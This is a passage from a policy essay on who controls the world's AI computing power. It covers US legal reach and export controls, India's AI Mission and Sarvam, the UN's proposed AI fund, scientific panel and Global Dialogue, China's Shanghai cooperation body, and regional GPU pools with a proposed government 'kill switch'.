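American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half by value. The main weakness in these figures is the last row, the projects whose operators are unidentified. If American firms run none of them, their share of investment stays at 48%, and if they run all of them, it rises to 84%. Richardson and colleagues wrote that foreign companies operate projects worth about 53% of the total. That is slightly too high, because they added the American and Chinese shares, and some of the Chinese-run projects are in China.

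By one estimate, the US government could claim some authority over 76% of the world's computing. That figure combines the roughly 54% on American soil, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group, with 48% of the remaining 46%. The two datasets measure different things, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted, so the estimate is best read as "most" of the world's computing.

Newer evidence on government-backed projects shows a similar pattern. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, covered 185 such projects as of June 2026. More than three-fifths disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company. Nvidia supplied 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in June, though some of these may have partners they did not disclose.

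### How American law reaches machines abroad

The CLOUD Act relies on a state's authority over its own companies abroad, so a company that runs a data centre in another country gives its home government what Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook". The host country also has a claim to the building, and which government prevails depends on what the company does and what the two governments negotiate. Using an Indian operator removes this particular hook.

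A country that owns and runs its own AI computing system can still depend on the United States for the chips. American export controls still apply to advanced chips after their first sale, so the US government can set conditions on a machine that no American company owns or runs. In a study of 775 projects, every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced GPUs freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The Mission's present fleet could have taken up to three-quarters of such a quota. In May 2025, two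 days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Indian planners had therefore faced a limit on their national programme for four months, with no say in its introduction or withdrawal.

Export controls have since shifted from where chips are sent to who uses them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, in any country, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This complicates India's plan to let the Mission's suppliers sell to anyone in the world. An Indian company with Nvidia chips in Navi Mumbai may now need American permission to take on a large Chinese customer.

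### Building or renting

Security of supply is the best argument for building computing capacity at home instead of renting it from abroad. A foreign provider can end a rental contract quickly, or its government can order it to, but chips already installed at home keep working if new exports stop. This protection fades as the chips age, because replacements come from the same few companies.

It is harder to show that owning data centres gives governments bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates, which has money and cheap energy, kept Chinese technology out of its AI data centres in return for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, says Africa will deal with any supplier that can deliver GPUs. A choice of suppliers may well improve the terms a government gets, but a government can play Huawei off against Nvidia without owning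 a data centre.

Vivek Raghavan, who makes the argument from language, has a commercial interest in it as a co-founder of Sarvam. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he called for Indian models that work by voice and in Indian languages. Such models are needed, but building them mainly requires data and skilled people. As Subbarao told Singh, "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". Many governments start from an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run, and adapt it with local text. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 national model projects that named their starting point had used Meta's Llama.

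Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it. Renting computing power suits that aim, because a country can start at once and stop paying when it no longer needs the machines. However, the Kenyan startups Qhala and Amini have had staff work at night, when foreign computing time is cheaper.

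A World Bank trade model covering 85 countries suggests that production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%, presumably because everyone buys the same expensive chips and only the costs of power, land and labour vary. This gives both sides of the debate some support, since building at home costs few countries much extra but also saves them little. How heavily the chips are used affects costs far more. If only 22% of them are busy, each hour of useful work bears the cost of about four and a half hours of capacity, which far outweighs a 20% difference in production costs.

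The fiscal objection to India's AI Mission is that the money could do more elsewhere. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, points out that computing takes over 40% of the Mission's budget, although its price falls every year without public help. Sahdev would rather spend on data in India's many languages, which no foreign company will collect for India. However, a startup that waits for cheaper chips falls behind competitors that don't wait.

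Sahdev also warns that GPUs lose most of their value within a few years. So far the private suppliers have borne that loss, but the five-year purchases would shift much of it to the state.

Few poorer countries can spend on India's scale. In the CNAS index, ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. The University of Cape Town is setting up a shared cluster for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million, and expects the cluster to have around 100 users in its first year. Brookings (2026) recommends that governments pursue "managed interdependence" instead of full independence by working out where they depend on others, spreading their purchases among several suppliers, and insisting on standards that let them switch.

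Technology companies also sell products that fall between building computing capacity and renting it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These can give a customer more control over where its data is stored and where a model runs, but the customer often still depends on the seller in other ways. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, keeps government data inside the emirate, on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a cloud that Oracle operates. That may be enough for a government worried about leaks, but it offers much less protection against American sanctions.

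### Citizens, the state and its chosen firms

A national programme can move power from foreign companies to a government without giving citizens more power. In India, the state is the largest user of its own scheme. Government entities had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, while startups and other small firms had 46. These figures don't show whether public bodies use the computing to improve clinics or to increase surveillance.

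Sarvam shows how closely a chosen firm and the state can become tied. Besides subsidising its computing, the government may take a 1–2% stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reported that Sarvam signed a five-year agreement in October 2026 to build AI applications for the armed forces. A stake would give taxpayers a share of any profit, but it would also make the government an investor in a company it subsidises, buys from and regulates.

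Public support also does not guarantee that a firm will serve the public aim. In November 2026, the same week that Raghavan warned of a digital colony, Sarvam drew an online backlash for selling access to Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash*, 2026). The company replied that the service runs on GPUs it bought with private money, and the government denied any misuse of its support (Amar Ujala, *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद*, 2026). In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan put more of the blame on policy. They argue that the government has backed selected companies without building the industry around them.

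There is some evidence of wider benefit. Students and small firms have had access to H100s at prices below those available commercially, and public institutions have adopted 20 AI tools from the Mission's competitions. But the government has published far more about chips supplied than about hours used or people helped. According to the available figures, one company received more computing time than 237 other projects combined, while most of the chips had no user.

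## Attempts to share computing power and decision-making, 2025–2026

Few poor countries can pay for a programme like India's. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres how voluntary contributions might pay for AI capacity in those countries. Guterres responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" based on their computing, data, skilled workers, national strategies, foreign partnerships and digital economies.

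| Tier | Name | Computing | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 2 | AI ready | Mid-sized national data centres or clusters | Development banks, mixed public and private finance |
| 3 | AI-enabled | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Development banks, mixed public and private finance |
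| 4 | AI developers | Enough to train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The tiers have no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of chips, so two analysts could put the same country in different tiers. Their main use is to match countries with types of finance. Private investors see little return in tiers 0 and 1, which is the argument for a public fund.

### What the proposed fund would buy

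Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each would get a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some trained people, local data, existing models to adapt, and a small amount of domestic computing power, supplemented by rented cloud services. The fund would also help governments write national AI strategies, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The report puts the initial cost at $1–3 billion.

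The fund is small for the job. The UN counts 92 vulnerable states (the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small islands). An equal split would give each $11–33 million, roughly three to eight times the grant for the University of Cape Town's cluster, and that money would also have to pay for training and data. The fund's lower figure is less than India budgeted for its own Mission. The United Nations scientific panel on AI projects that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the fund's upper figure in about a day and a half. A fund of this size could help a health ministry test and adapt an existing model, but it would barely affect who owns the world's computing.

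Most of the ideas for raising the money depend on voluntary contributions. For example, large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. The report's precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency, or only about $130 million a year. France and other governments impose that charge by law, whereas platforms could stop donating whenever they liked.

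Bonds would make money available sooner, because investors would lend against donor governments' binding pledges to pay over 10–20 years, an arrangement already used for the vaccine alliance Gavi. This suits vaccination better than data centres, because donors would still be paying for GPUs long after the chips were obsolete. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if its government invested the same amount in AI. The government would have no more to spend overall and less choice about how to spend it.

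Companies could give computing time instead of cash. The United Nations financing report suggests that they might offer services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". This is probably the quickest way to get computing power to a tier 0 country, but it is close to what critics call digital colonialism, since the supplier gains customers and staff.

Larger promises already existed by mid-2025, including a resolution at the Global AI Summit on Africa to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent. According to the financing report, several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

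The UN's own fund has moved slowly. On 17 July 2026 Guterres promised to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In late November, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described it as something the Secretary-General "has proposed". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

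A UN-supported network of training centres has made a little more progress, with more than 20 countries, including China, having nominated centres by July 2026, according to Global Issues. The Advisory Body had wanted such centres to share compute as well as teach, but nomination does not in itself provide a centre with computing equipment.

### A scientific panel and the American objection

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the first two bodies on the Advisory Body's list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and publish an annual assessment of existing research. Its mandate includes "informing and improving capacity-building efforts", as quoted by the South Centre (2026), a think tank set up by developing countries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies,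 researchers and campaigners. Neither body has computing or development money to distribute, or authority over any state or company.

Guterres chose the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States had asked for a recorded vote on the panel, while the Assembly filled other posts that day without a vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions.

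The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay replied on behalf of China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

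The panel can't regulate anything and does not prescribe policy, so the complaint about regulation makes more sense as a warning about where UN talks might lead. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The American government is evidently willing to negotiate on AI, but it prefers talks with its main rival to a forum where it has one of 193 votes.

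Seats on the panel are distributed very differently from chips. Eight members come from African countries and two each from the United States and China. All members serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

In February 2026, in remarks on the appointments and at India's AI Impact Summit, Guterres (2026) said that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing". The summit series began at Bletchley, and this was its first meeting in the Global South. Shared evidence helps a small delegation follow the debate but doesn't give it the means to inspect a model.

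### What the panel found about power

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel found concentration along most of the supply chain. At several steps, one company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips. In high-speed memory, cloud services and selling access to models, the three largest firms in each market together hold over 60%. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so American and Chinese companies do not control every bottleneck.

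American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. China made about a third of the models with about 15% of the computing power in large known clusters. This comparison is rough because it counts small and large models equally and the computing data are incomplete, but it suggests that a country's share of computing power does not determine its share of notable models. Private companies made 91% of the models, so their managers make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

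The United Nations panel distinguishes between access to AI and the capacity to influence it. Influence takes infrastructure, skilled people, and officials who can understand and regulate the technology. Without these, a country may gain AI tools but lose practical control over their standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. The panel gives an example from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic in Asmara can use such a tool, but it has little chance of getting the developer to fix it.

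This dependence extends beyond the South. The panel found that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Its members thought building AI had become so demanding that countries might have to pool their money, data, energy and computing power. They also thought the proposed global fund "may help".

Some of the panel's broader claims rest on less evidence. The panel warned that concentrated AI "could enable authoritarian capture". It also wrote that countries increasingly need computing within their borders for autonomy and leverage, though the evidence is better for autonomy than for leverage. The panel repeated that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", this time crediting the UN's trade and development agency. The number matches the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which covered only seven selected initiatives.

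### Capacity and safety in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since every UN member belongs to the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Guterres probably meant specialised meetings and summits. If so, the Dialogue widened participation considerably.

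Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Governments and other participants ranked these differently. China had already urged the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Those who put safety first included Finlay (2026), who co-led the Dialogue's discussion on safe and secure AI and warned in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the risks "are at our front door".

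A government whose hospitals and schools barely use AI has good reason to ask for capacity first. It may see rules for the most advanced models as a matter for the countries that build them, and rich states could use safety as a reason to withhold technology. The counterargument is that poorer countries are more exposed when things go wrong. The panel found that they rely heavily on foreign software and have less capacity to limit the damage. An attack on a mobile payment system used in Nairobi would hurt people there no matter where the attacker's model was trained.

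Much of the work both builds local capacity and makes AI safer. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, so a laboratory in Dakar that tests them in Wolof does both. In November the panel published a brief on capacity-building that recommended this kind of testing. People focused on capacity and people focused on safety also partly agree about what is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

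The main conflict is over open-weight models. A country that downloads one can keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to local needs, and the developer cannot cut off access. But anyone else who downloads it can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. Open-weight models are the cheapest route to independence, but they become riskier as they become more capable. Governments will have another chance to discuss this at the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027 according to beSpacific's *UN*.

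### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting, China launched a separate body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. It began with 29 signatory countries, a number also given by Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Guterres was in Shanghai that day with Xi Jinping and other leaders. The next day, he said in a speech at the city's annual AI conference that "a handful of countries or companies" could not govern AI.

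Supporters can see the organisation as a voice for the South. Selective groups such as the G7 and the Council of Europe's drafting committee left out most developing countries, and the American government opposes even the UN's modest bodies. China has consistently called for help for developing countries since 2023. A government that wants training for its officials has little reason to refuse an offer just because it comes from Beijing.

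Sceptics can see the organisation as a Chinese sphere of influence. China has an interest in gathering countries around its technology while the United States restricts its access to chips, and members that train their engineers on Chinese systems may go on to buy them. Developing countries seem to have been somewhat cautious about joining. More than 140 states co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024, but the organisation had 29 signatories at its launch. Even if all 29 belonged to the Group of 77, more than three-quarters of that group's 134 members did not sign then. Some may have needed more time, since joining an organisation takes more than co-sponsoring a resolution.

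Both readings are plausible, and the membership list doesn't show which is right. Better evidence would be how much each member's vote counts, who funds the budget, and whether members can spend any aid they receive on equipment from other countries. If China paid for everything and chose the suppliers, members would have little control, however many joined.

Computing power is also the hardest resource for China to share. Its developers cannot freely buy the best American chips and need most of what they have. Models are much easier to give away, and Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight ones, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. A ministry can run these on its own machines without permission from anyone in China. Some Chinese influence may remain, because language models tend to reflect the ideology of their creators, according to research cited by the United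 Nations panel.

### Southern critics of both powers

Some campaigners from the South do not see China as an ally. Three days before the Geneva meeting, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a statement saying that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems". According to the summary in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), these companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Similarly, American and Chinese companies ran 95% of the regions with AI chips in the 2025 cloud census, although the census counted regions and not capacity.

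Besides criticising unequal access to computing power, the coalitions argue that the South supplies badly paid data workers, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but has no say in how companies develop it. Building more data centres in Africa or Latin America would not resolve these complaints, and could increase the demands on land and water.

They want the Dialogue to commit to "global public compute" and to apply a principle from climate treaties called common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, every state has duties, but states that have done more to cause a problem and can better afford to act have larger ones. Applied to AI, it could oblige the countries with the most computing power to pay the most, unlike a voluntary fund. This would be awkward for China, which its government calls a developing country but which hosts more AI computing power than any country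 except the United States. The United States and China would be the two largest payers, and neither has an obvious reason to agree.

### Shared chips and a "kill switch"

The most direct recent proposal for sharing computing power came from an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants suggested governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional GPU pools to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

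Subsidised chips can easily stand idle, as India's experience shows. A regional pool is more likely to keep them busy than a small national cluster because several countries share it. But if the Caribbean's pool were in Jamaica, Barbadian users would depend on Jamaican law and electricity, though part-ownership would give their government more say than a rental contract does.

Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. The framework would change who makes the rules if the United States accepted it, but US objections in February and September suggest that it won't accept easily.

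Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. This form of control doesn't require a data centre, but a country of fewer than 300,000 people can't easily dictate terms to a large AI company. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting a set of AI security principles. Small states would be more likely to get Mottley's switch if they jointly made it a condition of entry to their markets.
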